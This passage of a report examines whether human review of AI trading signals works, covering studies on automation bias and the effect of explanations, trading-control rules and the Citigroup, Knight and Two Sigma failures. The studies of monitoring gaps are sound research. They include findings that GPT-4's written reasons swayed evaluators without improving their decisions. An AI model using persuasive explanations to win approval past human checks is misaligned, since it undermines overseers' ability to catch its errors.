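An AI that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss, and participants received no feedback that might have revealed this. A trader using a sound signal that is right 52% of the time faces similar odds on any single trade, but learns the outcome.

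### Which errors people catch

How well people catch errors depends heavily on the type of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error. Each worker saw the table, the figure and a short list of rules about which figures counted.

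Workers caught 82% of the typing errors, such as two swapped digits. When the AI's figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, they caught about 77%. When the figure was in the right place but broke one of the rules, they caught only 31%. Only 21% of them accepted a figure that looked wrong but was right.

The misplaced decimal point in XYZ's accounts resembles a typing error, so a manager who compared the model's profit figure with the published one would probably notice it. Beck and colleagues put both numbers on the same screen and asked whether they matched, whereas the manager sees a proposal to buy 40,000 shares and would have to open the accounts to discover that anything was wrong. The 82% is therefore probably too optimistic for a trading desk. Time would also be a problem, because the workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables,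 and at that pace the Monday list would take 48 minutes.

The planted errors were also far more common than bad signals usually are. Four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues used to measure performance were wrong. A manager who expects one or two bad signals in a hundred has much less reason to stay alert.

Sele and Chugunova (2024) reached a more worrying conclusion in *Putting a human in the loop*, but it applies less well to trading than it first appears. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. A computer model or another person supplied a recommendation based on nine facts about each pupil. The study let 184 participants adjust the recommendation and required the other 108 to accept it.

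The participants who could adjust the model's recommendations did so 63% of the time, so they were not simply accepting them. Yet their predictions were slightly worse, missing the pupil's true rank by 18.0 percentile points on average instead of 17.4. They were less likely to adjust a recommendation with a large error (60%) than one with a smaller error (64%), and when they did adjust, they changed the recommendations with large errors by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail to act as an "emergency brake".

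The experiment counted an error as large if the recommendation missed the pupil's actual result by at least 26 points. Participants had the same nine facts as the model and often no way of knowing that a particular pupil had done unexpectedly well or badly, so they probably couldn't have recognised most of these errors. Similarly, a trader who hadn't heard that XYZ's factory had burned down would have no reason to doubt a forecast that its shares would rise that week. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a manager would let an absurd order through, though it is good evidence that people without extra information can override a model most of the time and achieve nothing by it.

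The paper also makes a weaker claim about automation bias than the researchers' own summary, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs. The summary reports that participants were less likely to adjust recommendations from an algorithm than from a person. In the paper, they were about equally likely to adjust either, but they changed the algorithm's recommendations by slightly less.

### When the model gives its reasons

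A firm might give traders explanations of a model's output to help them catch more errors. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, found that whether explanations help depends on the type of error. They asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for credit, and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision in each of five cases. Two decisions were right. In the other three, the algorithm had used incorrect data, relied too much on one fact, or failed to consider relevant facts.

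One group saw all the data available to the algorithm but no explanation of how it reached its decision. The other groups received some explanation. The table shows the share of people who correctly challenged each wrong decision.

| What people saw | Incorrect data | Too much weight on one fact | Relevant facts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the available data | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| The facts that mattered to the decision | 94% | 71% | 40% |
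| A combination of the two | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| The combination plus the exact rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

Explanations made people slightly better at noticing incorrect data but much worse at noticing what the algorithm had left out. The explanations also made people more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who knew the algorithm's reasoning checked whether it had followed that reasoning, not whether the reasoning was sound.

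The participants were consumers judging invented loans, not staff who review decisions for a living, but the same thing could plausibly happen with the XYZ order. Suppose the screen lists the model's main reasons for buying, including a 9,900% rise in profit. Anyone reading that would suspect a data error. Now suppose the accounts are correct, but XYZ agreed to a takeover on Sunday night. The screen shows rising profit, heavy trading and a strong month for the share price. These reasons are all true and favour buying, and a manager who checks each one may never think to look for news.

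An AI's written reasons can persuade people without improving their decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 228 people who screened 48 entries to a contest for new ideas in global health. Some worked alone, some saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail each entry, and some also saw its written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI did better than people working alone. Those who saw reasons agreed with the AI more often than those who saw only its verdict, but their decisions were no better.

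An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, found that seeing GPT-4's reasons made no difference when it rejected an entry for failing a factual requirement, but evaluators who saw them followed its rejections on matters of opinion 12 percentage points more often. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the AI also persuaded evaluators to go against an expert panel's judgement and pass up promising ideas.

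Agreeing with the AI was not necessarily a mistake, since nobody can say for certain which early ideas deserved to pass. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may give better reasons or merely more convincing ones. But a trading signal is often more like a matter of opinion than a matter of fact. A manager can't look up whether XYZ will rise by 2%, so a fluent paragraph about the company's prospects may persuade the manager without providing any way to check the forecast. The FMSB's sales traders, who read AI-written summaries before quoting a price, face the same temptation to agree.

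Matschak and colleagues propose an explanation for this in their experiment with used cars, where half the participants saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. People who found the AI's reasoning clear tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible for the result, and people with those attitudes gave up more right answers. However, the researchers measured the attitudes with a questionnaire after the task, so some participants may have judged the AI competent because they had just followed it. The correlation between receiving explanations and giving up right answers was 0.105, which could easily be chance among 200 people.

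Explanations can still help a person who knows something the model doesn't. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports a lending experiment in which participants undervalued explanations that complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. A manager who has read about XYZ's takeover needs to know whether the model has already taken it into account. An on-screen note that the model has used no news since Friday evening would answer that question and would probably be more useful than a list of reasons to buy.

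### Experts doing their own work

Professional traders might object that students and online volunteers have little reason to care about their answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support for this objection. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unrelated to their jobs. The evidence of bias was much weaker in the few where experts did their own kind of work. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work.

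This is the best reason to think that the laboratory results exaggerate the problem on trading desks, but the comparison is rough. The survey's list of nine studies includes one study twice, and the groups it divides them into add up to ten. No researcher assigned experts and novices to the same tasks across these studies, so the tasks may explain the difference. Most of the studies that found bias involved predicting the future, which the survey describes as harder and more likely to make people lean on an AI. Traders' work is also prediction, so they may lean on a model despite their expertise.

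Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they appear to include rounds where the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets were still less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice from the AI.

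Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, and the public did so in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful because the comparison seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. The comparison includes 516 rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%, or about 519).

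The lower rate of wrong switches among cadets is more convincing, though its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues point to the academy's training in technology and decision-making, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right in practice compared with the public's 52%, although their rate of wrong switches was still lower after the researchers accounted for this. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public, when people had more experience of AI.

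The cadets also responded to claims about their adviser's reliability, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. A trading firm could use this finding by marking signals based on little data, such as forecasts for newly listed companies.

Other evidence suggests that experience is not enough. In the contest for health ideas, the AI's reasons swayed experts as much as everyone else, though Lane and colleagues counted anyone affiliated with the contest's organiser, including its financial sponsors, as an expert. Experience also did not help the German bankers improve on the AI's advice.

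Staff in Catalan prisons use a program called RisCanvi to assess how likely inmates are to reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only about 18% of its positive predictions prove correct. Their agreement rate is almost the same as that of the trading desk that follows 97 signals out of 100. These figures don't prove that the staff are careless. If few inmates reoffend, even a reasonable warning will usually not be followed by a new offence, and the staff may have no better way to tell which inmates are dangerous.

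### Quick but noisy feedback

Traders differ from most participants in these experiments because they soon learn how each decision turned out. Sele and Chugunova gave their participants no feedback, and neither did Matschak and colleagues. A portfolio manager knows within a week whether a stock rose. This feedback should help managers learn, but the results are so noisy that managers can also draw the wrong lesson from them.

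Suppose a sound model issues sixty signals a week and is right about the direction of a share 52% of the time. If the results are independent, it will get fewer than half of them right in about one week in three. If the model deteriorates and is right only 48% of the time, it will still get more than half right in about one week in three. A manager who judges the model by last week's results will often lose faith in the sound version and be satisfied with the faulty one. Even a manager who knew exactly what success rate to expect would need about 625 signals, or more than ten weeks, for a drop from 52% to 48% to reach twice its standard error.

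A model's bad weeks encourage algorithm aversion. In experiments published in 2015, which Tse and colleagues discuss, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform humans. People who haven't seen an algorithm make mistakes can trust it quite readily. When Sele and Chugunova offered participants a choice between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and 73% of the time if they could adjust the recommendation afterwards.

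The results from Beck and colleagues do not necessarily contradict this. The researchers gave some workers three wrong figures at the start and others three right ones, which made no clear difference to how the groups treated the remaining seven. But the workers had to find the errors themselves, and some may not have realised that the AI had started badly. A losing trade is much harder to overlook, so traders should be more prone to algorithm aversion than Beck's workers were, especially after a run of losses.

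Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. On a trading desk, a long profitable run could make the manager stop checking for takeovers and faulty data, even though those profits don't show whether next week's data will be correct.

Managers would learn more from reports of the model's errors than from the week's profit, but someone has to look for those errors. If the fund buys a stock because of a model error and the stock happens to rise that week, the fund makes money and nobody has any reason to investigate.

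### Workload and effort

How much work checking takes affects how often people do it. The 2025 survey reports that people depend more on AI as the number of variables in a task increases, and in those studies twelve variables counted as a lot. A trading model may have a thousand features. Beck and colleagues found that workers who took longer caught more errors but also wrongly rejected more correct figures. A manager who approves sixty trades in two minutes has two seconds for each, less than the cadets had to recognise an aircraft.

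Small differences in effort also affect how often people reject figures. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the correct one. The second group missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse.

Many trading desks create the same imbalance by letting a manager approve a trade with one click but asking for a written reason to refuse it. This may be sensible if most refusals are mistakes, since it discourages those based on vague feelings. But it will probably also let some bad signals through, one of which could cost more than many needless refusals. The proposal to ask for a checkable reason before a manager cancels a trade has this drawback too. A firm could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

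Whether traders form their own view before or after seeing the model's output may also matter. RisCanvi's users see the program's assessment first and then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests that this encourages people to comply, because they never have to state their own judgement. The survey cites several studies in which people used AI more appropriately after forming their own view of the case. A portfolio manager could read the weekend's company news before opening the model's list, and would then be less likely to miss the takeover of XYZ.

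Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that motivating people to oversee an AI can become harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a manager spends four minutes on each signal and catches 80% of recognisable errors. If 2% of signals contain such errors, the manager will catch one about every four hours. If a better model cuts that rate to 0.2%, the manager will catch one about every 42 hours, or roughly once in a full working week of checking. A bonus for each catch would then have to be ten times as large to pay the same for an hour of checking.

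### Pay and blame

Paying people for accuracy doesn't reliably make them notice more. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was tiny, and most workers had little chance of winning it, so a trader's pay might have a stronger effect. But the workers may already have been doing their best, in which case more money wouldn't have helped them understand the rules they kept missing.

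Pay can also make people avoid information. Some of Chan's explanations showed that the AI gave women or non-white borrowers worse scores. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the AI, even though its recommendation was the most profitable. When their bonuses depended on the borrowers repaying, participants still asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. This avoidance faded when the researchers presented the explanations as purely financial, so participants seem to have been avoiding an uncomfortable moral choice rather than information in general. A trader paid on profit might likewise prefer not to ask why a strategy is doing so well if it might be manipulating the market.

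Blame probably affects traders' ordinary decisions more often. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the harm is the same. On a desk where orders go out unless somebody stops them, a trader is therefore likely to be blamed more for stopping a good order than for letting a bad one through. The difference should be smaller where a person must approve every trade, because approving is also an action. Matschak and colleagues' participants gave up right answers more often when they held the AI responsible for the result, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

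Even a modest imbalance in blame could greatly reduce the number of bad signals that traders refuse. Suppose that approving a bad trade and refusing a good one would cost the firm the same amount. The firm would then want the manager to refuse any trade that is more likely to be bad than good. Let p be the probability that the trade is bad, and suppose that the manager receives k times as much blame for a losing override as for a losing signal. A manager who wants to avoid blame will refuse only if:

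p > k ÷ (1 + k)

If k is 1, the manager refuses any trade that is more than 50% likely to be bad, as the firm would want. If k is 3, the threshold rises to 75%, so a manager who is 70% sure that XYZ's profit figure is wrong, and has no time to check it, will approve the order.

Blame can also make managers refuse too many trades. After a faulty order has caused a large, public loss, they may fear approving another one more than refusing a good trade, which would push k below 1. A firm can limit both problems by judging managers on what they could have known at the time. A manager who refused XYZ over a suspicious profit figure would then not be penalised, even if the figure turned out to be right and the shares went up.

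## Whether limits, alerts and shutdown powers make up for rare overrides

An automatic limit on order size works the same way whether the manager is alert, tired or worried about blame, so defenders of rare overrides want firms to rely on controls around the model rather than a person's judgement of each trade. The EU and the US both require many of these controls, and official accounts of three expensive failures give some idea of what they can do.

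### The controls that EU law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, contains the EU's detailed rules. Investment firms that trade algorithmically must check their orders automatically before sending them to a trading venue. The table lists the main checks, with invented limits for the fund that trades XYZ.

| Control | What it does | Invented limit |
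|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders at prices outside a set range | 5% either side of the last price |
| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth too much money | $5 million |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for too many shares | 100,000 shares |
| Message limit | Caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends | 50 a second |
| Execution throttle | Turns a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on | 200 executions |

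The model's order for 40,000 shares at $50 is worth $2 million and passes every check. If a software fault added a zero, the order would be for 400,000 shares worth $20 million, and the limits on value and volume would both stop it.

An execution algorithm could split that faulty order into pieces small enough to pass. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply the value and volume limits to the original order as well as to the pieces. It also expects them to check that the pieces don't add up to more than the original, which would catch a program that got stuck in a loop and kept buying.

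RTS 6 also requires the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team to monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem. According to ESMA, the head of the trading desk doesn't count as independent. The firm must have a "kill functionality", the power to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately.

A shutdown cancels open orders but doesn't undo completed trades. If the fund has already bought 30,000 of the 40,000 XYZ shares it meant to buy, it still owns them, and somebody has to decide whether to sell. RTS 6 requires firms to plan for this. A more basic weakness is that somebody has to decide to use the shutdown power. A throttle turns a strategy off automatically, but a person who receives an alert can dismiss it for the same reasons that managers approve bad signals.

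Many firms that invest on behalf of others have no direct connection to a trading venue, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. If the fund sends its XYZ order through a broker, the broker's limits apply. These limits can protect the broker from an order that the fund can't pay for or that looks like a typing error, but the broker has little reason to ask whether buying XYZ is a good idea.

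### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA regards hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold than the hard limit. The fund might warn at $3 million and block at $5 million.

ESMA doesn't count a limit as a hard block if the trader or the desk can get around it by changing its settings or splitting the order. Trading, risk management and compliance staff should all help set hard limits. A firm may let traders set their own soft limits if it trains them to choose sensible ones, but repeated warnings from soft limits should alert the monitoring staff.

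ESMA also recommends that traders should have to do something active to dismiss a soft block, such as entering the order's details again. This makes it harder to click through a warning without reading it, but it won't help much if nearly all the warnings are false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 signals are recognisable errors. Four of the errors lead to orders large enough to trigger a warning, and so do 5% of the 980 sound signals, or 49. Only four of the 53 warnings, about 8%, then concern an error. A trader who dismisses every warning will be right 92% of the time, and the other 16 errors won't trigger a warning at all. (These figures are illustrative.)

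ESMA expects firms to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on when they set limits, and it specifically mentions reinforcement learning, neural networks and generative AI. Past orders don't reliably show that range, because a model that has never proposed an order above $4 million could propose a much larger one when it receives data unlike its training data.

### Sending an order that a control has blocked

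Sometimes a blocked order is correct, for example when a client has put a large sum into the fund and the manager really does want 400,000 shares of XYZ. RTS 6 lets a firm send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, as a temporary exception for a specific trade. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it. ESMA adds that traders shouldn't override a hard block, even with somebody else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed its settings.

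This is far more demanding than the single click that approves a signal on many desks, which makes sense because a blocked order has already failed a test. But it means that people review most carefully the orders that are unusually large or oddly priced, and these don't include the XYZ order with the misplaced decimal point.

The US equivalent is the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. Some brokers had been letting clients send orders straight to exchanges without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains why catching errors afterwards isn't enough. If a faulty program sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in the two minutes it took staff to notice.

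The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers with direct access to a market to reject orders that would exceed credit, capital, price or size limits, or that appear to be duplicates. A trader's involvement doesn't exempt an order. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) accepts manual checks only for orders that people handle entirely by hand, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone and writes on a paper ticket.

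The US rule has no procedure like the EU's for sending a blocked order. The broker can adjust its limits during the day but must not let anyone else do so. The closest parallel is in FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, expects firms to document why they adjusted a credit or capital limit and to make sure that temporary changes revert. The EU's approach looks safer, because a limit that a broker raises for one order will also let other orders through until somebody lowers it.

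### Citigroup's mistyped basket

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader had several chances to notice the error. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed the basket's value as −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader. Other boxes on the same screen showed the correct total. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings at once, and chose to override them without reading the full list. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the value of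 the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

The automatic controls stopped most of the basket (the figures are rounded):

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created the basket by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
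| Orders could still trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. An index of European shares outside the UK fell within five minutes to just over 4% below its previous close. The bank lost $48 million.

The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each order separately. The limit was $2 billion per order, and the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of a basket since 2013. That limit would have stopped all 349 orders, but the bank had never introduced it in London. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% at the start of the pandemic and hadn't reviewed it since.

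The staff responsible for monitoring the trades didn't stop them either. One team, covering for absent colleagues, failed to act on 284 alerts about very large orders. As the market fell, it phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's arm for supervising banks. That team first raised the problem by email at 9:31. The trader had already spotted a large, growing position in another system, found the mistake and cancelled the orders at 9:10, about 14 minutes after sending them.

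The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The PRA noted that traders could easily click through the warnings, a problem that ESMA's advice on active input addresses. That advice came from a review that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, almost certainly this one. But retyping the order might not have helped, because a trader who didn't realise that 58 million was in the wrong box could have put it there again. Asking the trader to type the basket's total value in dollars would have been a better test.

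After the incident, Citigroup gave the London desk a hard limit of $4 billion per basket. The limit would block another $444 billion mistake, but it would let through a $580 million basket that a trader meant to enter as $58 million. To catch an error of that size, the bank would probably have to rely on the trader reading a soft warning.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In July 2012, the US broker Knight Capital installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its share orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), new orders activated old code on that server. The code no longer kept track of how many shares it had traded, so it continued sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades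 in response to 212 small customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight's staff could have noticed the fault before trading began. An internal system sent them 97 emails about an error that morning, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Heavy trading also made the screen's figures late and inaccurate.

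The staff needed to disconnect the system from the market, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so. They tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to run the faulty code as well.

Knight's case is good evidence for automatic limits. A control that compared the shares going out with the shares customers had ordered could have stopped the problem almost at once, and ESMA now expects firms to make this kind of comparison. A shutdown button alone would have done less, because people who don't understand a problem may hesitate to stop everything. But a rule requiring controls doesn't guarantee good ones. The Market Access Rule had been in force for about a year by then, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied with it.

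### Two Sigma's model changes

In January 2025, the SEC (2025) announced settled charges that Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, had failed to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its investment models, along with related compliance and supervision failures. An employee had changed model parameters without proper control. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower protection rules.

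People at Two Sigma knew about the weakness, but the firm didn't do enough to fix it. It could have restricted who could change the models and required a second person to approve each change. Limits on price and size would have been a poor substitute, because a changed parameter can make a model choose different trades without making any of them look unusual. A portfolio manager reviewing those trades one at a time would have struggled to spot the problem for the same reason.

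RTS 6 has a control for this kind of problem, although it is an EU rule. Firms must record each material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change.

### Wrong trades that pass every check

None of these incidents involved a trader following a bad machine-learning signal. Citigroup's trader typed the order, and Knight's customers had chosen what to buy and sell. Two Sigma comes closest because its models chose investments, but the SEC's case was about control over the models, not a trader's approval of their proposals. Official notices may be a poor source of examples of traders following bad signals, because a fund that loses money on one plausible trade hasn't disrupted the market and may never discover that the signal was faulty.

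Automatic limits are good at catching orders that are too large, too far from the market price or too frequent, but the XYZ order with the misplaced decimal point is none of these.

Pre-trade limits on order size may not catch an absurd forecast, because the program that turns forecasts into trades often caps each position. If the cap is $2 million, the fund will buy the same amount of XYZ whether the model forecasts a rise of 5% or 200%. The cap prevents a huge loss, but it also means the order looks normal when it reaches the pre-trade controls.

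The fund could catch this error earlier by checking the model's data. A simple program could hold back any signal based on a hundredfold rise in profit. Another could flag a frozen price feed, and ESMA mentions warnings about old data among the controls firms might use. Neither would detect Sunday night's takeover, which would need a third check that searched the news. Each check works only for a type of error that somebody has anticipated.

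Limits reduce losses even from the errors they don't block. If the maximum order value is $5 million, a bad purchase of a share that then falls 10% loses the fund no more than $500,000. This partly supports the view that limits can make up for rare overrides.

The protection is weaker when many errors have the same cause. If a corrupted file spoiled all sixty proposals on the Monday list, each for $2 million, the fund could trade $120 million on bad data without breaking any limit on a single order. A limit on the week's total trading might not help if the fund normally places sixty orders of that size each week. But a manager who opened the first three companies' accounts and found the same impossible rise in profit in all of them could stop the whole list.

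## How supervisors and firms test whether oversight is real

A manager could stop a whole list of corrupted signals by reading three companies' accounts, but a supervisor can't easily find out whether the manager ever reads any, because supervisors work mainly from documents that firms write about themselves. A firm can learn more because it can record what its traders do, test them and check the trades they approve.

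### What EU supervisors ask for

A firm that trades algorithmically must assess itself against RTS 6 every year and write a validation report. The assessment covers its trading systems, algorithms and strategies, how it approves them, and how it would keep operating after a disruption. ESMA expects the firm to state whether it complies with each article of RTS 6 and explain why. Risk management staff lead the assessment, internal auditors review the result if the firm has them, and senior management approves it.

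Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II specifically addresses AI, so ESMA's 2026 briefing relies on existing duties, under which national supervisors should look at how each firm has taken AI into account in its self-assessment. Firms must also ensure that their compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and ESMA infers from this that a firm should be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. For example, a compliance officer who knows that the XYZ model uses no news after Friday evening can ask how the desk finds out about weekend takeovers, a question that probably wouldn't occur to someone who knows only that the model uses machine learning.

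In its briefing, ESMA advises firms to count how often each pre-trade control is triggered over a set period and to use the figures to judge whether the limits are right. This is the closest ESMA comes to requesting an override rate. It doesn't ask firms to count the signals that traders reject, so a firm that follows the briefing may not know how often its traders override the model.

The Dutch regulator, the AFM, is already using the briefing. Its *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), published on 1 April, announced that it would request validation reports from some investment firms and banks in the third quarter. The AFM counts AI among its priorities and expects trading algorithms to be explainable and auditable, with clear lines of accountability. It had published no findings from these reports by early December. A firm could meet all these expectations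 without saying how often its traders reject a signal or whether they would notice a bad one.

Many asset managers may lack the basic records needed to test whether oversight is real. AFM's *Model risk management by asset managers* (2025) reports that of 250 Dutch firms, 34% had a dedicated model governance structure, 27% kept a model inventory and 23% had a validation process. Many of the 250 are small and may use few models, so these figures don't show that the rest are careless. But a firm without an inventory could struggle to identify which version of a model generated a past trading signal. Some firms tracked warning signs, such as the number of unvalidated models in use or the number of reported deviations in model output, but the AFM's examples don't include overrides.

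### What a transaction report reveals

EU investment firms also report their trades to their national supervisor, normally by the end of the next working day. Since 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/590 has required these reports to identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the firm, and the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. Firms identify a person by a national identifier, such as a passport number, and an algorithm by a code they have assigned to it.

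These fields can't describe shared decisions. Suppose the portfolio manager approves the model's proposal to buy 40,000 shares of XYZ. The investment decision field has room for only one answer, so the firm must enter either the manager, which makes the trade look like a human decision, or the model, which makes it look automatic. Either way, the supervisor can't tell from the field that a model proposed the trade and a person approved it.

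Refused signals are a bigger problem because they lead to no trade, and so no report. If the manager cuts the XYZ order to 10,000 shares, the report shows only the 10,000 bought, not the other 30,000. Trading venues keep records of cancelled orders as well as completed ones, but a refused signal never becomes an order. A supervisor therefore can't calculate an override rate from trade reports or venue records.

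The fields could still help a supervisor check what a firm tells its clients. If a firm advertises that its managers make every decision but reports an algorithm as the decision-maker for 95% of its trades, the supervisor has good reason to ask for the desk's own records. The mismatch might only reflect how the firm fills in the form, so it wouldn't justify a penalty on its own. Many fund managers aren't investment firms under EU law and generally don't file these reports.

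### What the UK's regulator looks at

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. The regulator read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, requested further data and held meetings. The self-assessments were better than in its 2018 review, but some firms had left out whole elements of RTS 6. The review doesn't mention overrides, which is unsurprising because many such firms trade too fast for anyone to review a signal.

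The FCA does discuss another kind of challenge, in which compliance staff question developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market. At some firms, compliance staff knew the technology well and did this, but at others they knew too little to challenge much. Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm, however small. The FCA counts this as good practice, but it could also shift rubber-stamping to the senior manager, since someone who receives fifty minor changes a month has much the same job as a portfolio manager with sixty proposals.

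The FCA followed up only lightly. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, says that the regulator used attestations with two of the firms. These are formal statements, usually from a senior manager, that the firm has fixed or will fix a problem. By September 2025, the FCA had made no further data requests since the review.

If a UK firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This gives managers a personal reason to test whether traders catch errors and to act on the results, because they can then show that they took such steps. But the rule could also discourage testing, because a record showing that traders missed half the errors could be used against a manager who then did nothing.

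The FCA has since published more about AI but has avoided detailed rules. According to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025), one of its executives told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules" and would rely on its existing standards. In October 2026, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collected examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and from schemes in which firms test AI. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes these examples as help in applying the existing framework. But David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

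In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for AI that acts on its own. *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that the FCA reminded firms that regulatory obligations stay with them and their senior managers. Firms must therefore work out for themselves what adequate human review involves, and some doubt that human review can keep up with the AI. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants told the Bank of England their existing controls were under strain as generative and agentic AI moved into core processes.

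### The United States and Asia

US regulators pay more attention to the people who build trading algorithms than to those who approve the trades. FINRA's 2015 guidance covers how brokers should develop, test and monitor algorithms. Since 2017, anyone mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares has had to register with FINRA as a securities trader and pass an exam. The SEC requires investment advisers to record who recommended each trade and who placed the order, but an adviser could name the same portfolio manager as both for all sixty trades on the Monday list.

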